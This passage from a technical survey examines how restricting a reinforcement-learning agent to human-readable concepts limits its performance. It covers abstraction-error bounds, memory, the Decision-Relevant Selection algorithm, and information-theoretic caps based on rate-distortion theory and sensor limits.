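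Abel and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is meaningless once it exceeds the highest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, this happens when ε exceeds (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 for γ = 0.9 and 0.005 for γ = 0.99.

### Where the looseness comes from

Part of the problem is that ε counts actions the agent would never take. The 1.9 in the loop comes entirely from staying, which the best policy never does in that cell. For the action it does take, the merged states differ by only 0.1.

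The other part is the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), which comes from planning in the averaged model. The unavoidable cost is about the best policy that the concepts allow, however the agent finds it, and for that policy a shorter argument gives a better bound. For each cell and action, take the midpoint between the highest and lowest action value in the cell. Every state's true action value is within ε/2 of this midpoint. If the agent always picks the action with the highest midpoint, it sacrifices at most ε per step, because it can be wrong by ε/2 about the action it picks and by ε/2 about the best one. Therefore

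unavoidable cost ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

In the loop this comes to 19, a twentieth of 380 but still useless. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) tightens a different bound of Abel's, which compares the rewards and transitions of merged states instead of their action values. Suppose the simplified model gives the cell {1, 2, 4} a reward of 0.5 and predicts that a move from it reaches state 3 half the time. The error in rewards adds 2 × 0.5/0.1 = 10 to the bound, and the error in transitions adds 0.9 × 1/0.01 = 90.

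| Bound for "the state is divisible by 3" | Largest loss it permits |
|---|---|
| Abel and colleagues, 2ε/(1 − γ)² | 380 |
| Subramanian and colleagues, from errors in rewards and transitions | 100 |
| Best policy through the concepts, ε/(1 − γ) | 19 |
| Largest actual sacrifice, repeated at every step, 0.9/(1 − γ) | 9 |
| True loss from the worst starting state | 0.9 |

Only the fourth bound improves on the obvious limit of 10, and it requires knowing the policy. It is still ten times too high because the agent leaves state 1 only once.

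A developer who gets a bound of 380 has learned nothing about the concept set and has no reason to reject it. The bound doesn't rank concept sets reliably either. The concept "the state is 4" merges states 1, 2 and 3, so it also has an ε of 1.9 and a bound of 380. But an agent that has only this concept averages about 7.3, a loss of about 2.2, which is five times the loss from "the state is divisible by 3". If the agent stays put in the merged cell, it gets stuck in state 2, and if it moves, it keeps leaving the states that give reward. The bounds are most useful when ε is zero or very close to it, because they then guarantee that the loss is small.

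Van Roy (2006), in *Performance Loss Bounds for Approximate Value Iteration with State Aggregation*, shows that an agent that plans with merged states can actually lose as much as the squared factor allows, when the error is measured by how much the states' values vary within a cell. His example has two cells and measures performance by cost. Each cell has one main state, where the agent ends up, and many others that it leaves after a single step. These other states carry a one-time cost of 0.2 in the first cell and a one-time reward of 0.2 in the second. The main states have no cost, except that an agent in the second cell's main state incurs a charge if it stays there. It can avoid the charge by moving to the first cell at no cost.

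With equal weights on all states, the averaged model treats the 0.2 as recurring at every step. For γ = 0.9, the first cell then seems to give a total reward of −2 and the second a total of 2. The agent would therefore accept a penalty of almost 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 per step to stay in the second cell, and would lose almost 36 in total. The same two cells also allow the policy of moving, which loses nothing, so the unavoidable loss is zero and the whole loss comes from how the agent planned.

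Van Roy shows that weighting each state by how often the agent visits it removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound on the loss averaged over those visits. In the example, rarely visited states then no longer distort the averages. Some learning algorithms weight states this way automatically, because they learn from the states they pass through. But suitable weights don't always exist, and he knows of no algorithm that is guaranteed to find them for a broad class of problems.

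The losses are often much smaller than the bound. Abel and colleagues merged states in five small problems with γ = 0.95, where the highest possible value is 20. In one, a taxi has to pick up passengers and deliver them. The merged version kept its full value at ε = 0.02, where the bound permits a loss of 16, but performance collapsed just beyond that. The researchers explain that the taxi can't earn anything once the merging hides a fact it needs to reach its goal. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, the value declined smoothly because many different policies were nearly optimal. A developer who removes concepts one at a time from a goal-directed agent should probably expect a sudden collapse like the taxi's, with no warning beforehand.

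### What memory changes

So far the agent has chosen each action from its current concepts alone. An unrestricted agent in a Markov decision process does not need memory. But a bottleneck hides part of the state, which makes the problem *partially observed*, so earlier concepts may supply information that the current ones leave out.

Suppose the agent in the four-box problem first learns whether the prize's box number is even, then whether it is above two, and then names a box. If it remembers the first answer, it can identify the box and its value is 1, but if it has only the second answer, two boxes remain and its value is 0.5. The bottleneck passes on one bit at a time in both cases. The unavoidable loss from a concept set therefore depends on whether the policy has memory, and anyone comparing agents should state whether their policies do.

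The information an agent needs may lie many steps in the past. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem with four states, two of which share a description. An agent can enter the merged pair and repeat one action any number of times without learning which of the two states it is in. To predict what the other action will do, it has to remember where it was before it entered, so no fixed number of recent steps is always enough.

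According to *The act of remembering* (2020), the best policy without memory can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy that uses the whole history. *Influence-aware Memory Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) credits this 1994 result to Singh and colleagues.

But memory doesn't always help. In the loop with "the state is divisible by 3", an agent that remembers all its past concepts and actions still averages 9.0725. If it moves right once and doesn't reach state 3, it knows only that it is now in state 1 or 2, and moving right again is still its best choice. If it could also remember its rewards, its average would rise to 9.275. A reward of 0 followed by "not divisible by 3" would show that it had come from state 4 and was now in state 1, where it should stay. The agent would then be using information that its named concepts don't contain, so a developer who wants a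 strict bottleneck has to keep rewards out of the policy's memory or list them as a concept.

Remembering everything soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no concepts, there are over a billion possible sequences of descriptions after three steps. The classic summary of a history is the *belief state*, which is the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. It contains all the agent needs to act optimally. But *Divide-and-Remember* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written instructions, notes that the belief state grows with the number of states, which rules it out for robots with cameras. How best to build a compact memory is still an open design question.

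Subramanian and colleagues provide the general theory. An *information state* is any summary of the history that works as well as the full history for predicting the expected reward of each action and the summary's own next value. An agent can earn as much expected reward by acting on such a summary as by acting on the full history. In one of their examples, a machine's wear is visible only when somebody inspects it. The condition found at the last inspection and the time since then together form an information state. A person can name and check both, so an interpretable bottleneck could contain only these two facts without reducing the expected reward the agent can earn.

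An *approximate information state* makes the same two predictions with some error. Let ε_r be the largest error in predicting the reward, and δ the largest error in predicting the summary's next value, as a distance between probability distributions. Then the loss compared with the best policy that uses the full history is at most

2(ε_r + γρδ)/(1 − γ),

where ρ reflects how strongly the values in the approximate model depend on the summary. A memory built from past concepts is a summary of the full history, so this bound covers bottlenecks with memory. The errors don't require knowing the optimal policy, and Subramanian and colleagues train networks to reduce them directly from experience. The bound can still be very loose, because ρ may itself grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ).

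The form of the agent's memory also affects whether a person can read it. A recurrent neural network that receives only concepts can't store anything the concepts didn't contain, but its internal numbers have no names. *The act of remembering* describes an alternative in which the agent has a separate memory and extra actions for writing to it. If each entry is a named fact, such as "the number was even", a person can read the agent's memory as easily as its current concepts. Such an agent is hard to train. Earlier researchers who tried this approach relied on imitation because rewards alone gave the agent too little guidance on what to write.

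### Choosing concepts with Decision-Relevant Selection

A developer usually has more candidate concepts than a person could follow. Choosing the best k of them is hard even with perfect concept predictors and known action values. Raman and colleagues prove this by showing that a fast method would also solve *weighted maximum coverage*, the standard hard problem of picking a limited number of sets to cover the most valuable items. Their algorithm, *Decision-Relevant Selection* (DRS), chooses concepts using abstraction error instead of training a policy for every possible selection.

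DRS starts from a policy trained without concepts and estimates its action values. It then looks at pairs of states. Let D(s, s′) be the Q-distance between two states, and let Y(s, s′) be 1 if the selection separates them and 0 if it doesn't. The algorithm minimises

Σ D(s, s′) · (1 − Y(s, s′)),

the total Q-distance between states that remain merged, subject to four constraints:

- It may select at most k concepts.
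- A pair counts as separated only if at least one selected concept differs between the two states.
- A pair may count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
- Of the pairs in which the original policy acts differently, the selection must separate at least a fraction ρ. (This ρ is unrelated to the one in the previous bound.)

In the loop with k = 1, DRS picks "the state is even" over "the state is divisible by 3" because it leaves a smaller total distance between merged states. The total is 0 for "the state is even", because the states it merges have identical action values. It is 3.8 for "the state is divisible by 3", which merges state 1 with states 2 and 4, each 1.9 away from it.

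The third constraint connects this total to the bound. Without it, the algorithm could accept one very harmful merger in exchange for avoiding many minor ones. Raman and colleagues prove that DRS finds the selection with the smallest abstraction error when this constraint is included and ρ = 0. But their experiments drop the constraint and set ρ to 0.75, because the strict version performed worse on one of the two tasks where they compared the versions, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version used in their experiments. Abstraction error tracks the real loss only loosely, so it isn't surprising that minimising it exactly can do worse than minimising the total.

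The next guarantee covers errors in the estimated action values. If every estimate is within η of the truth, each Q-distance is off by at most 2η. The selection that looks best under the estimates then has an abstraction error at most 4η above the true minimum, because the estimates can understate its error by 2η and overstate the error of the true best selection by 2η. A small η therefore keeps ε near its minimum, but it can still loosen the value bound a lot. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, the extra 0.04 in ε adds 8 to a bound on a quantity that can't exceed 10. The experimental evidence is more encouraging. In MiniGrid, a grid world where the agent fetches a key to open a door, DRS still chose concepts that gave optimal performance when the original policy had trained for only 100,000 steps.

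Errors in the concepts themselves are more serious. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary can choose where each predictor errs, no selection of concepts is safe, however rare the errors are. The adversary picks the two states with the largest Q-distance and, in one of them, flips every concept that distinguishes them. The two states then have the same description, so the abstraction error is as large as it can be. This takes at most one wrong state per concept. In the loop, suppose the predictor for "the state is even" errs only in state 2. The agent then can't distinguish states 1, 2 and 3, and its average falls from 9.5 to about 7.3.

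Random errors are easier to handle. If a predictor is right with probability p and its errors are independent, two states that differ in a concept still get different predictions with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is about 0.91 for p = 0.95 and 0.75 for p = 0.85. The DRS-log variant uses these probabilities, so it favors separating important pairs with more than one concept. Two independent concepts that are each 85% accurate separate a pair about 94% of the time.

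### How well the selected concepts worked

Raman and colleagues tested DRS on five tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), MiniGrid, the video games Pong and Boxing, and choosing insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient. The candidate concepts were thresholds on readable quantities, such as "ball velocity is below −1". There were 12 for CartPole, 44 for MiniGrid and 228 for Pong, and each method could keep a quarter of them. The comparison methods chose concepts at random, by how evenly each split the states ("variance"), or by how much each one alone reduced the spread of action values ("greedy"). The researchers converted rewards to a scale from 0 to 100 and ran everything six times.

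With perfect concept values, DRS did best on four of the five tasks.

| Task | DRS compared with the best other method |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 159% higher |
| Glucose control | 44% higher |
| MiniGrid | 28% higher |
| Boxing | 5% higher |
| Pong | Worse |

These percentages depend on each scale's zero point. For glucose control, the researchers set the range from the results of their trained policies, so the 44% has no clear meaning outside the experiment. The experiments also compare concept sets only with each other, not with an agent that has no bottleneck, so they show that selection matters but not how much performance an agent loses by using the selected concepts.

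In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts about which way the agent was facing, while the variance and greedy methods kept none. These concepts matter because the agent needs to know its direction to tell where a step forward will take it.

The poor result in Pong reversed when neural networks predicted the concepts from images. DRS and DRS-log were then the best or close to the best on all four tasks tested this way, and scored at least 58% above the alternatives in CartPole. The glucose task had no imperfect version because its predictors made no errors. Raman and colleagues suggest that in Pong the selected concepts allowed better use of uncertainty. A simpler explanation may be that the predictors passed on unrounded scores, making this a soft bottleneck. A score for "the ball is above the middle" can also indicate how far above the middle it is, so the policy may have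 received more information than from perfect yes-or-no answers.

Having too few concepts limited performance, however accurately they were predicted. In CartPole, agents with two concepts never scored above 38 out of 100. Agents whose predictors were 85% accurate never scored above 43, however many concepts they had. With three concepts and 95% accuracy, the score reached 77. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but in Pong and glucose control it wasn't enough for good performance. The MiniGrid training curves suggest that more concepts raised the level agents eventually reached, while more accurate predictors mainly helped them reach it sooner. This is consistent with missing concepts causing an unavoidable loss in performance and inaccurate ones slowing learning, although the CartPole curves were too noisy to confirm it.

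Choosing concepts well also made human corrections more useful. The researchers deliberately undertrained most of the agents, then corrected a random half of the concepts while the agents acted. After the corrections, DRS had the highest reward on all four tasks, by 87% in MiniGrid and 40% in CartPole but only 4% in Pong and 0.5% in Boxing. Their theorem predicting this advantage assumes that a lower abstraction error never comes with a lower value. That assumption fails even in their own four-state loop, where "the state is divisible by 3" and "the state is 4" have equal abstraction errors and very different values.

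The last experiment tested whether an algorithm could replace human selection. The standard dataset of bird photographs labels 312 attributes, and most researchers use a hand-picked subset of 112. Identifying a species takes only one step, so the Q-distance between two birds is 0 if they belong to the same species and 1 otherwise. When allowed 112 concepts, DRS picked the same ones people had. With only 80, it came within 0.6% of the performance of the full hand-picked set. The variance method, which ignores decisions, matched both results because the attributes that vary most among birds are also the ones that best distinguish species. Considering decisions helped only in tasks with many steps, where a concept can vary a lot without affecting what the agent should do.

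## Bounding the loss from below by counting bits

The bounds in the previous section limit how much an agent can lose, but they don't show that it must lose anything. A bound of 380, for example, is compatible with a loss of zero. To show that a concept bottleneck must cause some loss, a developer needs an upper bound on the value of every policy that reads only the concepts, however large its network and however good its training. If that upper bound is 0.8 and some unrestricted agent achieves a value of 1, the bottleneck causes a loss of at least 0.2.

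Information theory can provide such a cap. An agent that receives only a few bits about its situation can't often fit its actions to that situation, however it uses those bits.

### The rate-distortion function

Rate-distortion theory began as a theory of lossy compression. In *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) define its central quantity, the *rate-distortion function* R(D), as the fewest bits a compressed version must keep about the original to hold the average distortion at or below D. Distortion can be any measure of the error from using the compressed version in place of the original.

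For an agent, the natural distortion is lost reward. *Support sufficiency as action-sufficient compression* (2026) makes this choice and points out how it changes the problem: the agent doesn't have to reconstruct the state, only to pick an action that isn't much worse than the best one. Writing S for the state and A for the action,

R(D) = the smallest mutual information I(S; A) for which the average lost reward is at most D.

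The action A depends on the state S only through the concepts C, and processing can't create information, so I(S; A) can't exceed I(S; C). If the concepts carry fewer than R(D) bits about the state, every policy that reads only the concepts loses more than D.

In the four-box problem, the lost reward is the chance of naming the wrong box, so D is an error rate. The derivation takes three steps:

1. Before anything happens, the location of the prize is uncertain by 2 bits.
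2. Suppose somebody sees only which box the agent named. They don't know whether the agent was right, which is worth at most H(D) = −D·log₂D − (1 − D)·log₂(1 − D) bits. If the agent was wrong, which happens with probability D, they also don't know which of the other three boxes holds the prize, which is worth at most log₂3 bits. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most H(D) + D·log₂3. This is *Fano's inequality*.
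3. The action therefore carries at least 2 − H(D) − D·log₂3 bits. An agent that names the right box with probability 1 − D and each wrong box with probability D/3 carries exactly that many, so the limit is attainable.

Hence

R(D) = 2 − H(D) − D·log₂3

for error rates up to 0.75, which an agent can reach by guessing. Beyond that, R(D) is zero.

| Value (1 − D) | Bits needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 |
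| 0.811 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.25 | 0 |

One bit therefore allows a value of at most 0.811, and any one-bit concept must cost at least 0.189 in this task.

The function depends on the task as well as the state. In the earlier task where one box holds a trap, an agent that opens one of the three safe boxes at random needs only 0.42 bits to avoid all loss. "The number is even" carries more than that, which fits the finding that using it causes no loss in that task.

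### Why the even-or-odd concept falls short of the cap

"Even" carries one bit, which caps the reward at 0.811, but the best policy that uses it earns 0.5, so the cap is valid but loose. By the formula, earning 0.5 requires only 0.21 bits, so about 0.79 bits of the concept contribute nothing to the reward.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, derive a formula that splits the bits of information in an answer into the minimum that its error rate requires and two kinds of surplus. One kind appears when some answers are more reliable than others, and the other when a wrong answer still provides information about the right one.

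| Concept | Minimum for a value of 0.5 | Surplus from uneven reliability | Surplus from informative errors | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Even" | 0.21 | 0 | 0.79 | 1 |
| "The number is 1" | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.81 |

An agent that knows the number is even and wrongly names box 2 then knows that the prize is in box 4. That knowledge uses up most of the bit, but the task doesn't reward second guesses. An agent told whether the number is 1 is sometimes certain and sometimes close to guessing, and this unevenness also uses up bits.

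The earlier noisy reading gets the most from one bit, reaching 0.811 because it spreads its errors equally over the wrong boxes. No developer would choose it as a concept, because it isn't a fact that a person could check. People choose concepts they can name, and a nameable fact usually divides the possible situations sharply, regardless of where the rewards lie. A fixed set of human concepts will therefore rarely come close to the best use of its bits.

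A cruder count works better for hard concepts. If the concepts allow K different descriptions and no reward is negative, the agent can earn at most K times the best reward available without any observation. The action the agent chooses for a description earns no more in the situations with that description than it would if the agent took it in every situation, which is at most the reward of the best blind action. Adding up over the K descriptions gives the factor K. In the four-box problem, "even" has two descriptions and blind guessing earns 0.25, so the cap is 0.5, which is exactly the most the agent can earn with that concept.

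*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a version for noisy signals, in which the factor is the sum of each reading's highest probability in any state. For the noisy reading the factor is 4 × 0.811, and multiplying it by 0.25 gives 0.811, which is again exact. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016), which studies how much a computer system reveals to an attacker, notes that a factor of this kind holds for every prior and every way of scoring the attacker's guess.

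The two caps can be far apart. Suppose the 200 species in Koh and colleagues' bird classifier were equally common and the bottleneck passed on only five hard yes-or-no attributes. The five-bit limit alone would allow an accuracy of up to about 76%. But five attributes have only 32 possible descriptions, so the classifier could name at most 32 species, and its accuracy couldn't exceed 16%. With seven attributes, the cap from counting descriptions is 64%. With eight, there are 256 descriptions, enough for every species, so counting them no longer limits accuracy.

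### The concept layer as a sensor

Most agents face tasks with more complicated rewards than right or wrong. In *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022) derive a cap on what a robot can achieve with its sensors, for any task whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. One example they give is whether a self-driving car with only cameras is limited compared with one that has more kinds of sensor. A concept layer fits their framework directly because it acts as the policy's only sensor.

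Their cap depends on the *best reward without observation*, R⊥, and on the mutual information I between the sensor's reading and the state. R⊥ is the most the agent can earn by committing to one action in advance. If such an action earns a high reward, the agent needs little from the sensor, so the sensor's quality alone can't determine the cap.

To combine the two, they use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, it is

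d(p‖q) = p·log₂(p/q) + (1 − p)·log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The *divergence inverse* runs this backwards: given q and a number of bits c, it is the largest p for which d(p‖q) is at most c. The theorem for a single step is then

best reward with the sensor ≤ the largest p with d(p‖R⊥) ≤ I.

Majumdar and colleagues call the right-hand side the *task-relevant information potential*.

The proof compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same policy but takes its readings from a fixed distribution, independent of the state. The twin therefore can't earn more than R⊥ on average. The two differ only in whether their readings depend on the state, and the mutual information I measures that dependence. Since processing can't increase a divergence, the divergence between their average rewards is at most I. The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the cap applies to every policy.

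In the four-box problem, R⊥ is 0.25 and "even" supplies one bit. Expanding d(p‖0.25) gives 2 − H(p) − (1 − p)·log₂3. Because H(p) equals H(1 − p), this is the rate-distortion function with D = 1 − p, and the cap on accuracy is again 0.811. The simplified form of Fano's inequality in many textbooks gives a weaker cap of (I + 1)/log₂n for n equally likely options. Here that cap is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which doesn't restrict accuracy.

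The theorem also holds for a family of other divergences, provided the same one measures both the information and the gap in rewards. Each divergence gives a valid cap, so a developer can compute several and keep the lowest. The choice of divergence makes a large difference for "even".

| Method | Cap on the value of "even" |
|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence (mutual information) | 0.811 |
| Total variation distance | 0.75 |
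| Pearson χ² divergence | 0.683 |
| Counting descriptions | 0.5 |
| True best value | 0.5 |

The mutual-information cap is useful only when it falls below 1, which requires R⊥ to be less than 2^(−I). For a concept set that carries ten bits, the best blind action would have to earn less than about 0.001. Many agents earn more than that without looking, and for them the cap does not rule out a perfect score. The cap is most useful for very small or very noisy concept sets, and for tasks in which a blind agent nearly always fails.

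### Many steps

Ordinary rate-distortion theory doesn't carry over neatly to agents that act repeatedly. As Arumugam and colleagues observe, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do later, so the distortion changes whenever the policy does. Majumdar and colleagues avoid this by working backwards from the last step. Let T be the number of steps and B_t the cap on the total reward from step t onwards, with B_T = 0. Then:

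1. Add the best expected reward for a blind action at step t to B_{t+1}, the cap for everything afterwards.
2. Divide by T − t, the number of steps left, so that the result lies between 0 and 1.
3. Apply the divergence inverse, using the information that the sensor supplies at step t.
4. Multiply by T − t to get B_t.

The state at step t depends on earlier actions, so the algorithm repeats this for every possible sequence of them.

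The caps can loosen quickly as steps are added. Suppose the prize stays where it is and the agent names a box twice, hearing "even" or "odd" each time. The second answer gives no new information, so the best total is 1. The caps are computed backwards, starting with 0.811 for the last step. For the first step, (0.25 + 0.811)/2 is 0.53, and one bit is enough to raise 0.53 to 1, so the cap on the total is 2, the highest possible score. Majumdar and colleagues partly fix this by computing the cap for a shorter horizon and adding the maximum reward of 1 for each remaining step. Here that gives a valid and slightly tighter cap of 0.811 + 1 = 1.811.

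### Bracketing the best achievable value

A cap can be far above the best achievable reward, and you can't tell how far from the cap alone. Majumdar and colleagues therefore compare each cap with the reward of an actual policy. The best achievable reward must lie between the two, because no policy can beat the cap and the best policy earns at least as much as the actual one.

The same reasoning bounds the unavoidable loss from a bottleneck on both sides. The loss is at least the score of some unrestricted agent minus the cap on what any agent can score through the concepts. It is at most the highest conceivable unrestricted score minus the score of some bottlenecked agent. In the laboratory where the unrestricted agent finds the prize 70% of the time, suppose the bottlenecked agent scores 0.4 because its concept predictor is faulty. Counting descriptions gives a cap of 0.5, so the unavoidable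 loss lies between 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The true loss is 0.5. With the looser cap of 0.811, the lower bound would be negative and therefore uninformative.

Majumdar and colleagues tried their method on three problems.

A robot stands in a row of five squares, with the goal in the middle and lava at the right-hand end. At each of five steps it earns 1 at the goal, 0 in the lava and 0.1 elsewhere. Its sensor reports the correct square with some probability and otherwise a random wrong one. A blind robot can average 3.425 by moving left, right and right again, which reaches the goal from any starting square outside the lava. When the sensor's reports are completely random, the algorithm gives a cap of 3.5 on the average reward. A robot with perfect sight would average 4.1, so losing all sight lowers the best possible average by between 0.6 and 0.675. An exact solver took about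 20 seconds for each noise level, and computing the cap took 0.2 seconds.

A robot moves sideways at up to 0.4 metres per second to stay under a falling ball. At each of five steps, it receives a reward of 1 if it is directly under the ball, falling to 0 if it is half a metre away. No fixed sequence of actions works well, because the ball is equally likely to drift left or right. The researchers computed caps on the reward for a range of sensor noise levels and compared them with a standard controller that plans ahead from a filtered estimate of the ball's position. With a noiseless sensor, this controller earned more than the cap for a sensor whose position error is typically half a metre. Even the best possible controller must therefore do worse with the noisier sensor.

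A robot chooses one of ten preset paths past six randomly placed cylinders and earns a reward of 1 if it doesn't hit anything. Its depth sensor measures distance along a number of rays, with random errors and occasional missed obstacles. With a 5-ray sensor, the cap on its chance of a safe passage is 0.79. A neural network with a 50-ray sensor reached about 0.86. Using 5 rays instead of 50 therefore lowers the best achievable chance by at least 0.07, although nobody knows the best policy for either sensor. The researchers estimated the cap from simulated samples and chose the margin so that the cap holds with 95% confidence. Similarly, the success rate of a network whose sensor reached 1.5 metres was above the cap for a sensor that reached 0.9 metres.

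The obstacle result is the closest model for an experiment on concepts. A developer would replace the 5-ray sensor with the concept layer and the 50-ray network with an ordinary unrestricted agent. The unrestricted agent doesn't have to be optimal, since further training could only raise the proven loss. If a bottlenecked agent beat its cap, it would have to be getting information from outside its named concepts.

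### The free-energy bound

The older multi-step method gives a cap that is too loose, especially when observation matters most. It measures the sensor's information along action sequences fixed in advance, where nothing corrects the state as it drifts. An uncontrolled state usually wanders widely, and even a poor sensor provides a lot of information about a widely spread state. A good controller keeps the state within a narrow range, where the same sensor provides much less. The method therefore counts information that the agent would never get from a well-controlled system.

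Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, test their repair on a simple system that shows the size of the problem. A number drifts randomly and shrinks by 5% per step unless the controller pushes it. Without control, its typical distance from zero is 0.32. If the sensor's typical error is 0.1, each reading carries about 1.75 bits. The best controller for that sensor reduces the typical distance to about 0.13, and each reading then carries only about 0.7 bits.

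Pacelli and Theodorou work with costs to minimise instead of rewards, so their bound is a floor on the cost of any controller. As in the earlier proof, they compare the real system with one whose readings ignore the state. For that second system they compute the *free energy* of the cost,

F = −(1/β)·ln(average of e^(−β·cost)),

where β is an adjustable positive number. When β is close to zero, F is the ordinary average cost. As β grows, F moves towards the lowest cost that luck could produce. The floor is then

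lowest achievable cost ≥ F − I/β,

where I is the total information from the sensor, in units of 1.44 bits. F is taken for the fixed action sequence that makes it smallest, with the cost of the actions themselves added. Any β gives a valid floor, so one uses the β that gives the highest.

In the four-box example, the loss is 1 for a wrong box and 0 for the right one. A blind agent picks the right box a quarter of the time, so F = −(1/β)·ln(1/4 + 3/4·e^(−β)). One bit is 0.693 nats. The floor is highest when β is about 2.55, where it equals (1.177 − 0.693)/2.55 = 0.189, the same as before. But the free-energy bound also allows unbounded losses and continuous actions, which the older bound doesn't, and Pacelli and Theodorou show that the older bound is a special case of it.

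The repair uses the link between cost and information. If being far from the target has a high cost, a controller whose total cost is at most J must keep the state close to the target, which limits the information its sensor can supply to some amount I(J). Lowering J reduces I(J), and less information raises the lower bound on the cost. The *self-consistent* bound is the value of J that equals the lower bound computed from I(J). No controller can have a lower cost, because its sensor would then supply even less information, which would put the lower bound on its cost above J. There is only one such value, and a computer can find it by repeatedly halving an interval.

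In the drifting-number system, where the exact optimal cost is known, the self-consistent floor reaches over half of that cost when the sensor's typical error is about 2, and over 80% when the error is about 10. Pacelli and Theodorou describe the latter as moderate noise, but the uncontrolled number rarely strays beyond 1, so a sensor with an error of 10 is almost useless. The bound is therefore tightest where the agent is nearly blind. It is still informative there, because a blind controller's cost is roughly six times that of one with perfect sight, so a floor at 80% of the optimal cost shows that such a sensor must raise the cost more than fourfold.

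In the second, harder test, a simulated car drives at constant speed and must steer along a figure-eight using a sensor that shows its position but not its heading. Nobody knows the optimal cost, so the test compares the floor with the cost of a standard controller that treats the car as approximately linear. With a sensor error of 0.1, the self-consistent floor is about 10% of that controller's cost. The version that uses information from the uncontrolled car gives a negative floor, which is uninformative because costs can't be negative. The self-consistent floor is informative but weak, since the optimal cost could still be anywhere from about a tenth of the standard controller's cost up to all of it.

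### What a user must know

None of these bounds requires training an agent through the bottleneck, but all of them require a model of the task.

| Bound | What the user must supply |
|---|---|
| Rate-distortion function | The probability of each state, the reward of each action in each state, and the bits the concepts carry |
| Counting descriptions | The best reward without observation and the number of descriptions |
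| Majumdar and colleagues | A simulator, rewards between 0 and 1, a short list of actions, and the probability of each reading in each state |
| Pacelli and Theodorou | A simulator, separate costs for states and actions, and, for the self-consistent version, state costs that grow with distance and a sensor with known Gaussian noise |

Overestimating the information makes the caps looser but still valid. For hard concepts, a developer can therefore skip the measurement and use k bits, since k yes-or-no concepts can't carry more than that, whatever the predictor does. The free-energy bound needs a limit on total information, and k bits for each step provides one without assuming Gaussian noise. For soft concepts, no cap follows unless the developer rounds the values or adds a known amount of noise, because a real number can in principle carry unlimited information.

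The method of Majumdar and colleagues can't handle long tasks, because the number of action sequences it must enumerate grows exponentially with the number of steps. The ball-catching robot has nine speeds and five steps, which gives 6,561 sequences leading up to the last step. Ten actions and twenty steps would give 10¹⁹. The free-energy bound replaces this enumeration with an optimisation over sequences and handled 100 steps. But if the optimiser misses the true minimum, the resulting lower bound can be too high to be valid. Pacelli and Theodorou prove that this can't happen under certain conditions, though for the car they could check those conditions only approximately, from samples.

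### Uses on concept-based and language-model agents

Nobody appears to have published such a cap for a trained agent with named concepts. The nearest work on concept-based agents, *Escaping Local Views* (2026), uses related mathematics. It trains teams of agents to reconstruct the full state from their concepts and proves that this raises a lower bound on the information the concepts carry, but a cap on value needs an upper bound on that information.

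Researchers have applied similar bounds to language models, with text in place of the concepts. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) considers an agent that stores its memories in groups and finds them by reading a summary of each group. If what the agent reads carries B bits about which group is correct, and the agent may choose wrongly at most a fraction ε of the time, Fano's inequality limits the number of equally likely groups to 2^((B+1)/(1−ε)). With 3 bits and a 10% error rate, that is about 21 groups. The limit applies to any agent that chooses by reading the summaries, but it is loose because it uses the simplified form of the inequality.

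*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) proposes an upper limit on a language model's accuracy on questions that require several linked facts. If answering a question requires β bits and the model's output can carry C bits, accuracy can't exceed (C + 1)/β. The researchers tested two models from the Qwen3 family. On questions with four links, the larger model's score with step-by-step reasoning fell from 0.98 with a short context to 0.09 with one twenty times as long, and the drop followed the predicted shape. But they chose C and the parameters of β to fit those same scores, so the curve describes the models' performance and is not an independent bound on it. Also, when the context determines the answer, no uncertainty remains in Shannon's sense and the true information demand is zero, so the fitted demand probably measures how hard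 the answer is to work out.

That difficulty matters because language models often fail to use information they have. Karim and colleagues gave models a list of names and values and later asked for one of the values. In one setting, when Qwen2.5-3B answered wrongly, a simple classifier still recovered the correct value from the model's internal activity 74% of the time, against 2% by chance. A language model can therefore fall far below an information cap for reasons unrelated to the bottleneck.

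In *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, He, Narayan and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which a small model summarises a document and a larger one answers questions from the summary. The summary is a readable bottleneck, and they estimated how many bits it carried about the document. Summaries with more bits per token generally led to better answers. Their plots of error against information look like rate-distortion curves, but they show what particular models achieved rather than the best possible performance. The estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the number of documents in the sample, so it can understate the information in a good summary. It therefore can't safely serve as I in a cap.

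*Fundamental Limits of Prompt Compression* (Nagle, Girish and colleagues, 2024) computes an exact limit for a related problem. It finds the lowest error that any method could achieve when shortening a prompt to a given length for a fixed language model. On a small artificial dataset, most existing methods were far from this limit. Methods given the question in advance could do much better, because they could keep only the parts needed to answer it. The calculation covers every way of shortening the prompt for one particular reader, whereas a cap for a concept bottleneck would have to take the concepts as given and cover every possible reader. The calculation also measures length in tokens instead of bits, so its result can't be converted directly into a cap on what an agent could do with a given set of concepts.

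## Computing the whole trade-off between value and information

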